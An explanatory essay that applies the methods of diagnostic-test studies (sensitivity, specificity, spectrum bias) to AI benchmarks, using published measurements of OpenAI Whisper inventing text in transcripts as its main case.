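# Why benchmark claims about AI miss errors in real use, and what the evaluation of medical tests teaches

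## AI evaluation read as a medical test study

A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a scoring rule. AI developers use benchmarks to compare systems and support claims about accuracy, but some of those claims have missed errors that appeared in real use. Medicine had the same problem with diagnostic tests. A blood test or scan could perform very well in the study that introduced it and much worse in the clinic. From the late 1970s, medical researchers worked out reasons for the difference and ways to report it. Much of what they learned applies to AI systems, with some adjustments.

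OpenAI's Whisper, which converts speech to text, shows why AI evaluation is worth comparing with medical test studies. In *Introducing Whisper* (2022), OpenAI wrote that the system "approaches human level robustness and accuracy" on English speech. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through it in the spring of 2023 and confirmed that 187 of the transcripts, or 1.4%, contained phrases or sentences nobody had spoken. The rest of the text in those transcripts was often highly accurate. A system can evidently score close to a human listener and still make a kind of error that a person would hardly ever make.

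### What a benchmark score supports

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide a benchmark into a problem to solve, a dataset split into a training part and an evaluation part, a metric, and a public leaderboard. The score is an average. For a system f and n evaluation items, each with an input xᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ, it is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ is the penalty that the metric assigns to a single item. What a reader wants to know is the expected error, the average penalty over all the inputs that the same source could ever supply. The score is a good estimate of it if the evaluation items played no part in building the system, if they are independent draws from one source, and if there are enough of them.

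Going from "few errors on this dataset" to "few errors on similar datasets", and then to "good at recognising speech", takes further assumptions, each of which needs its own evidence. A claim that a system is robust, meaning that it stays accurate on inputs unlike those it was built or first tested on, depends on these steps. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls the last step predictive validity, meaning whether the score predicts performance in deployment.

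The direct way to find out how often an AI system makes a particular error in real use is to measure a field error rate, the share of sampled real uses in which that error occurs. Someone has to define the error, draw the sample and check every case in it. The 1.4% from Koenecke and colleagues is not a field error rate, because their recordings came from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews in which people retell fairy tales or describe pictures. Speakers with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, produced 5,335 of the segments. The rate in a hospital or an office could be higher or lower.

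Error rates from real use are scarce for AI systems in general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the frequent failure of pre-release tests to predict real-world behaviour. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 deployment cases from education, healthcare, software engineering and law in which systems did well on benchmarks but poorly in use. Because these are documented cases rather than a sample, they show that the gap recurs across fields but not how often it occurs.

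### The diagnostic accuracy study

Medical researchers measure the accuracy of a test, called the index test, by comparing its results in a group of patients with those of a reference standard, the best available method of establishing whether a patient has the condition. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting such studies, reserves the term "gold standard" for a reference standard that makes no errors. Few methods are error-free, and *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* explains that a study with an imperfect reference standard can show only how well the two methods agree.

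The results fit in a two-by-two table. The figures below follow from an example in *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market*, in which 1,000 people take a test and 5% have the condition.

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 45 (true positives) | 190 (false positives) | 235 |
| Test negative | 5 (false negatives) | 760 (true negatives) | 765 |
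| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without it who test negative, here 760 of 950, or 80%. Both divide by column totals. A patient with a positive result needs the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct. This divides by the top row's total, giving 45 of 235, or 19%.

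If half of the 1,000 people had the condition, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 450 true positives and 100 false positives, so the positive predictive value would be 82%. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* gives overall accuracy as sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence), where prevalence is the share of people who have the condition. Accuracy is therefore 85% when half the group is ill and 80.5% when 5% are, a small difference that hides the change in a positive result from probably right to probably wrong.

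### The same table for an AI system

The terms carry over as follows.

| Medical test study | AI evaluation | Speech recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Input | Audio clip |
| Index test | The AI system, with its version and settings | One Whisper model with one configuration |
| Test result | Output | Transcript, or no text |
| Reference standard | The method of establishing what is true | A careful human transcript |
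| False positive | Fabrication: content with no basis in the input or in fact | Text for words nobody spoke |
| False negative | Missing content | Speech left out of the transcript |

The medical-test framework is simplest to apply to whole audio clips. The "condition" is that the clip contains speech, and a "positive" result is that the system outputs text. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) uses this yes-or-no scoring because the usual measures don't work on clips without speech. Word error rate (WER) is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. When nobody speaks, the correct transcript has no words, so calculating WER would mean dividing by zero.

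Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, supply figures for both columns. They ran Whisper large-v3, the third version of the largest model, on 2,620 clips from LibriSpeech, a benchmark of people reading audiobooks aloud, and on 800 clips from ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds such as car horns and crowing roosters. The system rejected 0.04% of the speech clips as containing no speech and produced text for 44.25% of the others. Converted to counts, that gives:

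| | Clip contains speech | Clip contains no speech |
|---|---|---|
| System outputs text | 2,619 | 354 |
| System outputs nothing | 1 | 446 |

Sensitivity is 99.96% and specificity is about 56%. LibriSpeech can fill only the left-hand column, because every clip in it contains speech, and that column alone would make the system look nearly perfect. Such a benchmark is like a study that enrols only sick patients, which can measure how many cases a test misses but not how often it gives false alarms.

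It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and judge a system by specificity alone. Wang and colleagues retrained the whole text-generating half of Whisper on noise paired with blank transcripts. The share of non-speech clips that yielded text fell to 0.01%, which is almost perfect specificity. But the word error rate (WER) on LibriSpeech, a set of speech recordings, rose to 100%, which made the system useless for transcription.

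How much a user should trust a program's output depends on the mix of inputs, as trust in a medical test result depends on the mix of patients. Suppose that 95 in every 100 clips from a dictation program contain speech. With the sensitivity and specificity above, about 2% of the clips that yield text would contain no speech. For a recorder left running in a room where people talk half the time, the figure would be about 31%. These figures illustrate the calculation and are not forecasts, because the non-speech sounds in the test, such as roosters and car horns, differ from the pauses in a conversation. Taking the two columns from unrelated sources is also a known hazard in medicine. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) warn in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that sensitivity and specificity also shift with the mix of cases.

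Many medical tests have a threshold, such as the blood sugar level above which a doctor diagnoses diabetes, and so does Whisper. OpenAI trained the model to estimate the probability that a clip contains no speech, and the software discards the text when that probability exceeds a threshold, by default 0.6. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala varied the threshold for the medium-sized model. At 0.4, it produced text for 13% of non-speech clips and rejected 0.8% of real speech; at 0.7, the figures were 43% and 0.09%. A fabrication rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the threshold is reported with it.

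### Where the correspondence strains

A transcript can be any string of words, unlike a pregnancy test, which has only two possible results. In one of the recordings that Koenecke and colleagues used, the speaker says only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper's transcript opens with "Take the bread and add butter" and then adds "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." In the table of clips, this would be a true positive, because the clip contains speech and the system produced text. The WER would be 183%, from two substitutions and nine insertions for six spoken words. Writing "take" instead of "pick" would add as much to the WER as each word of the invented instruction.

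Catching the fabrication requires counting in a different unit. Koenecke and colleagues counted transcripts with at least one fabricated passage. An evaluator could also count sentences, and the positive predictive value would then be the share of written sentences that somebody spoke. Specificity has no meaning for sentences, because the true negatives would be the unlimited number of sentences that nobody spoke and the system did not write. A fabrication rate therefore has to be reported with its denominator, whether that is clips, transcripts, sentences or hours of audio.

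The index test is also harder to specify than a blood test. When Koenecke and colleagues ran the bread-and-butter clip again a month later, Whisper invented a different sentence, about dipping sticks in egg wash. The model itself also changed. After the first release, OpenAI trained a second version of the large model for two and a half times as long. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) then replaced most of the results in Whisper's technical paper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, with those of the newer model. The accuracy figures in the revised paper therefore mostly don't describe the original large model, which people can still run.

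Test settings can change the results even when the model stays the same. On UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 city noises, Wang and colleagues found that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 99.97% of clips, while Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found 76.08% for the same model and clips. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala applied the no-speech threshold and Wang and colleagues describe no such step, which may explain the difference. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) reports 40.3% for the same model on a much larger and more varied collection of 301,317 files, not counting outputs made up only of punctuation or symbols. All three figures are correct, but they measure slightly different things. The problem is greater for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. *Log analysis is necessary for credible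 evaluation of AI agents* (2026) notes that an agent benchmark may measure one particular combination of model, surrounding software and computing budget.

Bossuyt and colleagues ask researchers to state the intended use of a medical test, and a reader can then check whether the patients in the study suit that use. Radford and colleagues wanted a speech recogniser that works "out of the box" in a broad range of environments. People use automatic transcription for voice assistants, for medical care and for the surveillance of prisoners' phone calls, and there is no reason to expect the same proportion of silence, noise or impaired speech in all of them. Bengio and colleagues observe that general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, has such diverse uses that it is very hard to design tests that anticipate every failure. The medical approach still works if each use is evaluated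 separately. Each use has its own field error rate, so a developer who publishes a single figure has to specify which use it describes.

### Ranking, level and kind of error

People use a benchmark score to predict at least three things: which of several systems will do best in use, how often a given system will err, and what its errors will be like. Evidence for one of these predictions is often weak evidence for the others.

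Among the claims drawn from benchmarks, rankings have held up best. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, a benchmark in which systems sort photographs into 1,000 classes. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt its evaluation set in 2019, following the original procedure for collecting images, the systems did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. Later tests on other image collections also found large drops and stable rankings. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which methods are better but gives poor support to claims about absolute error rates. An engineer choosing between two models may need only the ranking, but a hospital deciding whether to use a model at all needs to know how often it makes mistakes.

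In speech recognition, too, the ranking can change from one dataset to another, at least when one of the competitors is human. Radford and colleagues report that recognisers trained on LibriSpeech match or beat a person on that benchmark but make roughly twice as many errors as a person on other datasets. Their explanation is that the recognisers had been trained on hundreds of hours of similar recordings and the person had not, so the same test measured different abilities in the two.

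A speech benchmark gives the least guidance about the kind of errors a model makes. In tests by Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, Whisper's small model and large-v3 had nearly the same word error rate (WER) on the easier LibriSpeech recordings, 4.04% and 4.06%, and large-v3 did clearly better on the harder ones, with 5.87% against 8.38%. But on clips without speech, large-v3 produced text more often, for 44.25% of the ESC-50 clips and 76.08% of the UrbanSound8K clips, against 23.5% and 12.33% for the small model. A buyer who chose by WER would have picked the model that fabricates more text on noise.

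Wang and colleagues made the same point by changing the fabrication rate and measuring WER. They retrained three of the 20 attention heads in each layer of large-v3's text generator; attention heads are the components that determine which earlier parts of the data the model draws on at each step. The share of UrbanSound8K clips that yielded text fell from 99.97% to 15.51%, while WER on the easier LibriSpeech recordings rose from 2.12% to 2.19%. Two versions of one system therefore differed more than sixfold in how often they produced text from noise, but by less than a tenth of a percentage point on the standard benchmark. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends in its checklist that benchmark makers analyse common failure modes as well as scores. But analysing every error on a speech-only benchmark would not have revealed this one, because the benchmark lacks the inputs that provoke it.

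## Whisper: the claim, the evidence and the fabricated text

OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022 with a technical paper and a model that anyone can download and run. In its announcement, OpenAI claimed near-human accuracy and robustness, and Radford and colleagues repeated the claim in the paper's abstract. OpenAI also wrote in the announcement that Whisper made 50% fewer errors across many datasets than models specialised for LibriSpeech, the audiobook benchmark. OpenAI was therefore comparing Whisper with both people and other software, and it had much more evidence for the comparison with software.

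### The evidence for the claim

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, paired with transcripts that were already online. Radford and colleagues then tested it on existing speech datasets without first training it on any of them, because a model can learn quirks of a dataset that are no help anywhere else. For their main comparison they chose a version of wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser tuned on LibriSpeech, because its word error rate (WER) on the easier LibriSpeech recordings was the closest to Whisper's. Some of the results were:

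| Test set | Type of recording | WER, wav2vec 2.0 | WER, Whisper | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, easier part | Audiobooks | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0% |
| LibriSpeech, harder part | Audiobooks | 6.2% | 5.2% | 16.1% |
| Common Voice | Volunteers reading sentences | 29.9% | 9.0% | 69.9% |
| Switchboard | Telephone conversations | 28.3% | 13.8% | 51.2% |
| CHiME-6 | Dinner parties | 65.8% | 25.5% | 61.2% |
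| AMI, distant microphone | Meetings | 67.6% | 36.4% | 46.2% |
| Average of all 13 sets other than the first | | 29.3% | 12.8% | 55.2% |

This is good evidence that Whisper transcribes unfamiliar recordings better than a model specialised for LibriSpeech. But the 55.2% reduction in errors is relative to a model that did badly. Whisper still made more than one error for every three words in meetings recorded from a distance, and about one for every eight words on average.

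The scoring may have helped Whisper a little. Before counting errors, Radford and colleagues ran the transcripts through a program that removes harmless differences in style, such as "you're" for "you are". This lowered the WER by up to half on several datasets. They had developed the program while looking at Whisper's output, so they compared it with one that other researchers had written. The two programs gave similar results on most datasets, but on three, OpenAI's program reduced Whisper's WER noticeably more than it reduced other models' WER.

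The evidence on human performance is much more limited. Radford and colleagues took 25 recordings, including broadcasts, phone calls and meetings, and bought transcripts from five professional services. The four services that used only human transcribers had a combined WER a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's. The fifth, whose transcribers had computer assistance, had a WER 1.15 percentage points lower than Whisper's. The robustness comparison used only one person, whose results matched Whisper's within the margin of error.

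OpenAI also claimed that Whisper was robust to background noise. To test this, Radford and colleagues added white noise or pub chatter to LibriSpeech recordings. Every model got worse as the noise grew louder, but in heavy pub noise Whisper did better than the 14 models they compared it with. Every clip still contained speech, so the test couldn't show whether Whisper wrote words when there was only noise.

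### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI knew that Whisper could invent text. In a section on limitations, Radford and colleagues list "complete hallucination" among the remaining errors and define it as a transcript entirely unrelated to the audio. They describe such errors as "decidedly non-human". During development, they had also found that early versions tended to add a name for the speaker, because many transcripts on the web include speakers' names. The added names were plausible but almost always wrong. Further training on transcripts without names stopped this.

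Other problems required workarounds in the software that runs the model. Radford and colleagues found that Whisper's no-speech probability was not enough on its own to identify silence. The software therefore treats a segment as silent only if that probability is above its threshold and the average log-probability of the words, a measure of the model's confidence in its text, is below −1. If the text repeats itself or the model's confidence in it is low, the software tries again with more randomness in the choice of words.

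Radford and colleagues measured how each of these workarounds changed the WER on seven sets of long recordings. Together they lowered the average from 11.0% to 10.0%, and the silence check accounted for 0.4 points of the drop. An engineer who looked only at the WER could have taken that check for a minor refinement. The comparison with professional transcribers used all the workarounds, so its result applies to Whisper running in OpenAI's own software with those settings.

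OpenAI's *Whisper*, the model card for the later large-v3 model, warns more plainly that output may include text "not actually spoken in the audio input", and that this may be worse in languages with little training data. (A model card is a short document on a model's intended uses and limits. Hugging Face, which hosts this one, wrote parts of it.) The card advises against use in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts" and recommends that users test the model in their own setting before deploying it.

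Neither the paper nor the model card gives a fabrication rate, so a clinic that read both would know that Whisper sometimes invents text, but not whether to expect it once a day or once a year.

### Fabrications in recorded interviews

Koenecke and colleagues published the first large outside count of Whisper's fabrications. They used 13,140 audio segments, each roughly one sentence long and 10 seconds on average, from nearly 40 hours of interviews with 437 people in the United States. Speakers with aphasia accounted for 23 of those hours. The researchers ran each segment through OpenAI's service twice. A program flagged segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript, and the researchers checked those by hand. This method misses any fabrication that was identical both times, so the true number is probably higher.

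The 187 confirmed segments, 1.4% of the total, had a fabrication in at least one of the two runs. The two runs produced 26,280 transcripts, and 312 of them, or 1.2%, contained invented text, so someone who transcribes each recording only once would see a slightly lower rate than 1.4%.

Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of the 312 as harmful, or about one in 220 of all transcripts. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19%. In one segment, a speaker said that someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". Another 13% contained invented names, relationships or health problems. In 8%, the text imitated a video presenter or other authority. For example, after "Cinderella danced with the prince and...", Whisper wrote "Thank you for watching!" These labels describe the content of the text, and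 the study didn't follow anyone who had relied on it. The rest of the 312 were errors such as repeated phrases, which may confuse a reader but often leave the meaning intact.

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from the control group. If the groups' true rates were the same, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The gap was a little wider, 1.8% against 1.1%, when the researchers compared speakers of similar age, education and other characteristics.

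Pauses are one possible reason. On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the control group. But pauses only weakly predict which segments will contain fabrications. Among speakers with aphasia, the voiceless share averaged 42.4% in segments with fabrications and 40.6% in the others; in the control group, it was 16.2% and 15.4%. In a statistical model by Koenecke and colleagues that includes several factors at once, going from 15% to 41% voiceless audio raises the estimated odds of a fabrication by about 28%. Ten more spoken words raise them by about 75%, though longer speech also gives more opportunities for error. Pauses seem to contribute, but most segments with long pauses contained no invented text.

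In December 2023 the researchers reran the 187 segments, and only 12 still produced fabrications, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. Some improvement was likely because Whisper's output varies and the researchers had selected these segments for having failed. But 125 of the 187 had failed in both earlier runs, so chance is unlikely to explain a fall to 12. Koenecke and colleagues think updates to Whisper in late November were the likely cause. They also reran 250 random segments from the full set and found one new fabrication, which is compatible with a rate anywhere from almost zero to about 2%. The retest therefore shows that OpenAI had fixed many of the known failures, but it does not establish a new overall rate.

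None of the services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI produced a comparable fabrication on the 187 segments. However, the comparison favours these services because the researchers had picked the segments where Whisper had failed.

### Reports from users, and the missing field rate

In October 2024 the Associated Press interviewed more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers who had worked with Whisper. Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, reported much higher figures than 1.4%. A University of Michigan researcher who studied public meetings had found fabrications in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected. A machine learning engineer had at first found them in about half of more than 100 hours of transcripts, and another developer in nearly every one of his 26,000. (Schellmann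 was also one of Koenecke's co-authors, and the Pulitzer Center helped fund both projects, so the two investigations aren't fully independent.)

These figures conflict with the study less than they seem to, because a meeting transcript covers far more audio than a ten-second segment. If each ten-second segment independently had a 1.2% chance of containing a fabrication, a 22-minute recording would have an 80% chance of containing at least one. The calculation is rough, since Whisper processes long recordings in 30-second windows and errors may cluster, but it shows that "eight in ten" and "about one in a hundred" could describe the same system.

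Burke and Schellmann also found that hospitals were using Whisper despite OpenAI's advice against using it in high-risk domains. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a tool from Nabla, which had adapted Whisper to medical language. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million visits. The company said that it knew about the problem and was addressing it, and that clinicians had to edit and approve each note. But it erased the original audio, citing data safety, so nobody could later compare a transcript with what the patient had said.

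An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company continually studies how to reduce hallucinations, appreciated the researchers' findings and uses feedback in model updates. Burke and Schellmann do not report a fabrication rate from OpenAI.

The interviews with developers are convenience samples of people whom the reporters could find and who had noticed a problem. Other users have reported milder problems. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records*, a comparison of systems for dental dictation, describes fabrications from Whisper as present but "not widespread". *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025), a test on an archive of poetry recordings, reports that inserted words of all kinds made up 1.3 points of Whisper's 9.5% WER in the main trial, and that Whisper added nothing after the end of the audio. That test used a setting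 that skips long silences when the software detects a possible fabrication.

The AphasiaBank interviews aren't a sample of Whisper's use either. Speakers with aphasia supplied 41% of the segments, far more than their share of the population, which raises the rate slightly. Cutting the audio into single sentences probably lowers it, because it removes the long silences between speakers.

Nobody appears to have published a fabrication rate from a random sample of Whisper's actual use. Burke and Schellmann wrote that the full extent of the problem was "difficult to discern". Medical conversations are confidential, some companies delete the audio, and OpenAI can't observe copies of the model that people run on their own computers. A test on real recordings doesn't supply the rate if it measures a different error. *AI turns bodycam footage into text. Can it keep the speakers straight?* (Northeastern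 Global News, 2026) covers a test on police body-camera footage, but the headline finding is that AI often attributes words to the wrong speaker. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, searched 8,000 clips from each of seven public audio collections and found clear fabrications in 0.01% to 54.7% of them, depending on the collection, so a guess at the rate in actual use could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

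### Why Whisper writes words that nobody spoke

Whisper has two halves. The encoder turns up to 30 seconds of sound into a numerical description, and the decoder uses that description to write text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For a transcript made up of tokens w₁ to wₙ, the model calculates

P(w₁, …, wₙ | audio) = Π P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁, audio)

Each token therefore depends on both the sound and the text so far. Because the decoder uses the text so far, it is a language model, like the ones behind chatbots. This is often useful. For example, if a cough covers half a word, the rest of the sentence usually reveals the word. Radford and colleagues suspect this is partly why Whisper is robust.

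During a pause, the sound provides little information about the next word, so the preceding text has more influence. The decoder then tends to continue as transcripts on the web do, which would explain why a fairy tale ends with thanks to the viewers. OpenAI offers a similar hypothesis in the model card, that the model combines transcribing the audio with predicting the next word from its general knowledge of language. The software can also pass text from one 30-second window to the next as context, and Radford and colleagues warn that a mistake in one window may affect later ones.

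The training data may have made this worse. Radford and colleagues found many web transcripts that were incomplete or misaligned with their audio. They removed the worst sources, but any faulty transcripts that remained would have taught the model to write words that don't match the sound. They also included only some of the segments without speech, so Whisper had fewer examples where the right answer was to write nothing.

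One of OpenAI's workarounds may explain why the fabrications change from run to run. The variation surprised Koenecke and colleagues because they had left the randomness setting at zero. But the software Radford and colleagues describe starts at zero and raises the setting when the model's confidence is low. If OpenAI's service worked the same way, it would have added randomness in the very passages where the audio gave the decoder the least information.

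Several experiments support this account. Wang and colleagues tested Whisper and Conformer-CTC, a recogniser that labels short slices of sound instead of generating sentences, on a collection of city noises. Whisper produced text for nearly 100% of the clips, and Conformer-CTC for 13.5%. The two models differ in other ways, including their training, so the difference in design may not explain the whole gap.

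In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that the encoder's internal signals separate audio that leads to fabrications from audio that doesn't, most clearly in the deeper layers. When they adjusted those signals while the model was running, the share of non-speech clips that yielded text fell from 86.9% to 27.3% for large-v3, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. Whisper therefore seems to have much of the information it needs to output no text for such clips, but the decoder doesn't use it well.

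### Repairs and newer models

The simplest repairs don't change the model. Barański and colleagues collected the phrases that Whisper most often invents and built a filter that removes them from finished transcripts, which lowered the WER. The filter misses invented phrases that aren't in the collection, and it can delete real speech if someone did say "thank you for watching".

Developers also lose the safeguards in the software around Whisper when they run the model in different software. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers, has no setting for Whisper's no-speech threshold or for its confidence check. A company that read OpenAI's paper and ran the same model in vLLM could therefore lack the protections the paper describes.

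Changing the model itself can make it miss real speech if the training is one-sided. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose developers had added non-speech audio to its training. It produced text for 16.7% of silent clips, compared with 61.9% for large-v3. But it recovered only 41.1% of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for the model he used for comparison, and it produced nothing for 58% of clips with repeated speech. The developers had made Whisper less likely to produce text, but no better at telling speech from silence.

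Zolkepli therefore trained Whisper on silence and noise together with synthetic recordings of the phrases it tends to invent, so that it would learn to write "thank you for watching" only when someone says it. His best version wrote words on 2.4% of silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. The method helps reduce both invented text and missed speech, but on real recordings without voices the model still wrote words 47.8% of the time, down from 99.9%.

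OpenAI later announced other transcription models, including gpt-4o-transcribe, in *Introducing next-generation audio models in the API* (2025). It wrote that reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, had reduced hallucination, but the accuracy figures it gave were all word error rates.

In December 2025, OpenAI reported in *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) that a new version of gpt-4o-mini-transcribe produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than "Whisper v2" and about 70% fewer than earlier GPT-4o transcription models. The company tested it on background noise and on audio with varying gaps in the speech, including silence, a kind of test the 2022 paper lacked. The two percentages imply that the earlier GPT-4o models already fabricated text about a third as often as Whisper on this test. But Salama gives no absolute rate, which a hospital would need to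 know, because a 90% reduction could mean a fall from 50% of clips to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%.

In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Transcribe, for finished recordings, and GPT-Live-Transcribe, for live audio. OpenAI's *GPT-Live-Transcribe and GPT-Transcribe* reports that the live model had an error rate of 9.60% on a benchmark of real-world recordings in nine languages, compared with 11.65% for its predecessor. OpenAI again gave no fabrication rate. The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor* cites an outside benchmark on which GPT-Transcribe had a word error rate of 3.31%, about 0.7 percentage points lower than gpt-4o-transcribe.

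The new models also let users supply keywords they expect in the audio, such as the names of medicines, which is another possible source of fabrication. In its guide *Speech to text*, OpenAI tells users to check that these hints don't cause "unspoken terms to appear". OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) also recommends that customers test for inserted keywords and check how the system handles empty audio. These tests are sensible, but they require each customer to measure a fabrication rate that OpenAI could publish.

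OpenAI will shut down its gpt-4o-transcribe models and whisper-1, the original hosted version of Whisper, on February 26, 2027. The shutdown won't affect copies that people run themselves, and Zolkepli counts about 4.6 million downloads of large-v3 a month. Other developers have used Whisper's transcripts to train their own recognisers, after filtering out the fabrications. Zolkepli argues that this filtering removes the examples from which a new model could learn to write nothing, so these recognisers may have the same fault.

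## How the choice of test cases moves the error rate

How often Whisper invents text depends heavily on what it transcribes. Diagnostic tests have a similar weakness. In 1978, David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein asked why so many tests had looked excellent in early studies and then disappointed doctors. Part of their answer, as Usher-Smith and colleagues recount, was that the studies had covered too narrow a range of people with and without the disease.

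### The carcinoembryonic antigen test

One of Ransohoff and Feinstein's examples was a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a protein that many bowel tumours release. The group that discovered CEA found it in the blood of 35 of 36 patients with colon or rectal cancer, a sensitivity of 97%. But early studies mostly compared people with advanced cancer to healthy people. Doctors wanted to use the test on patients whose tumours were still small, or whose symptoms might have a harmless cause.

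Stevens, Mackay and Cullen (1975), in *Carcinoembryonic antigen in an unselected elderly population*, tested blood taken in 1969 from a much more ordinary group, 956 elderly people in Busselton, Western Australia, and checked their health records for the next four years. Of the 44 people with a positive result, six died of cancers associated with CEA. Of the 912 with a negative result, 18 developed such cancers. The test picked out six of the 24 people with a recorded cancer, or 25%. That figure may slightly understate how well the test detects cancer, because some of the tumours may not have existed in 1969.

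The false positives also depended on who was tested. Fifteen of the 44 people with a positive result were heavy smokers, two had pouches in the wall of the colon and one had a peptic ulcer. A control group of healthy volunteers would have included few such people, so it would have produced few such errors.

Later estimates are far below 97%. *Use of Tumor Markers in Gastrointestinal Cancers* pools many studies of CEA in colorectal cancer and finds a sensitivity of 53% and a specificity of 86%. Its reviewers judged 40% of their 151 studies to be at high risk of bias because of how researchers selected patients. The problem persists in *Diagnostic value of combined serum CEA and CA19-9 in colorectal cancer*, a 2026 review. It notes that some studies used healthy controls and others used patients with benign bowel disease, which may have distorted the pooled results.

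A medical test's error rate can depend on the mix of cases in the study that measures it. Medical researchers call this a spectrum effect. It becomes spectrum bias when that mix doesn't represent the people who will take the test.

### Why borderline cases produce the errors

Usher-Smith and colleagues explain the mechanism with conditions that doctors define by a cut-off. In their example, a person has diabetes if their true fasting blood sugar is at least 7.0 mmol/L. Nobody observes this true value, X, so the doctor compares the cut-off with a laboratory estimate, Z, which is slightly too high or too low. The diagnosis is wrong only if the measurement error puts Z on the other side of the cut-off from X.

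If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the chance of a wrong diagnosis for a person with true value X is

P(wrong) = Φ(−|X − c| / σ)

where c is the cut-off and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given point. Suppose, for illustration, that σ is 0.5 mmol/L. The test would then misclassify a person with a true value of 7.1 about 42% of the time. At 8.0 the figure is about 2%, and at 9.0 it is about one in 30,000. The equipment is equally precise for all three people, but nearly all the mistakes concern the first.

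A study's error rate therefore depends on how many of its participants are close to the cut-off. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated this in two populations, in each of which 20% of people had the disease. In the first, the true values formed a single bell curve, so many people were near the cut-off. The test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, and would misclassify 7% of people. In the second, the true values formed two separate humps, as they might if a researcher recruited patients from a hospital and controls from the community. Sensitivity rose to 98% and specificity to 99%, and the test would misclassify 1.2% of people.

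They also give the example of a pregnancy test. It would do very well at an antenatal clinic, where most women are either clearly pregnant or accompanying a friend or relative. In the wider community, some women would be in the first days of pregnancy, and the test would be more likely to miss them.

Other errors come from conditions that resemble the target. A blood test for heart failure measures B-type natriuretic peptide, which can also be high in people with kidney failure or high blood pressure in the lungs. A study that leaves these patients out will overstate the test's specificity.

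The comparison with AI needs care because the cases that are hard for a system may not look borderline to a person. Anyone can tell that a recording of an empty room contains no speech, yet such recordings are among those Whisper handles worst. Benchmark makers therefore can't find a system's difficult cases just by asking which items people find difficult.

### How large the effect is in medicine

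Researchers have estimated the size of the effect by comparing different studies of the same tests. They usually summarise accuracy as a diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among people with the condition divided by the odds among people without it:

DOR = (true positives × true negatives) / (false positives × false negatives)

A 1999 analysis covered 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests. The odds ratio was 3.0 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5) in studies that compared a diseased group with a separate control group as in studies of ordinary clinical patients. A test whose sensitivity and specificity are both 80% has an odds ratio of 16. Tripling that to 48 would make both figures appear to be about 87%.

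In a 2006 analysis of 487 studies, the estimated exaggeration was 4.9 times for studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls. But the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so the estimate is compatible with no effect. Only five of the studies had that design, and they covered only two tests. The exaggeration was severe for a test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol. In the same analysis, the exaggeration was more modest, 1.5 times (1.0 to 2.1), for studies that had not enrolled eligible patients one after another as they arrived. Together, the two analyses are good evidence that selection inflates measured accuracy, but they don't provide a correction factor for new tests.

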